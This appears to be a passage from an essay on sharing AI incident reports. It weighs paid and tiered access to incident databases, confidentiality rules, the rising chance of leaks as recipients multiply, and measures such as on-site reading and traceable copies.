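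According to Agarwal and Nene, AIAAIC let only premium members see its data on harms, so access depended on a paid subscription rather than need. A subscription pays for running a repository, but a company can buy one as easily as a university can.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would let participating organisations share security incidents, with governments as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina argues for keeping "reports confidential, lessons public". He would allow only exceptions that were narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and he would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication was safe.

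That principle works when readers can understand a lesson without knowing about the incident behind it. For example, the advice to count a test's answers before marking it as complete doesn't reveal which laboratory failed to do so. But if the advice appears a week after Ana's test, her manager may guess where it came from. The hub could wait and publish it with 20 other recommendations if no laboratory needs it urgently.

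The main objection to tiered access is that it moves the risk to the people with access. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation receiving the full reports has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 50, it is about 39%. Each extra recipient is another organisation that an attacker could break into or a court could order to hand over its files. Researchers who have read reports about a company may also take jobs there, and they would still remember what they read.

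A hub can reduce these risks by letting approved readers study reports on its own computers and recording which ones they open. It could also give each recipient a slightly different copy so that it can trace a leak, as an employer might. Both measures discourage deliberate leaks, but tracing a leak doesn't restore the reporter's anonymity.
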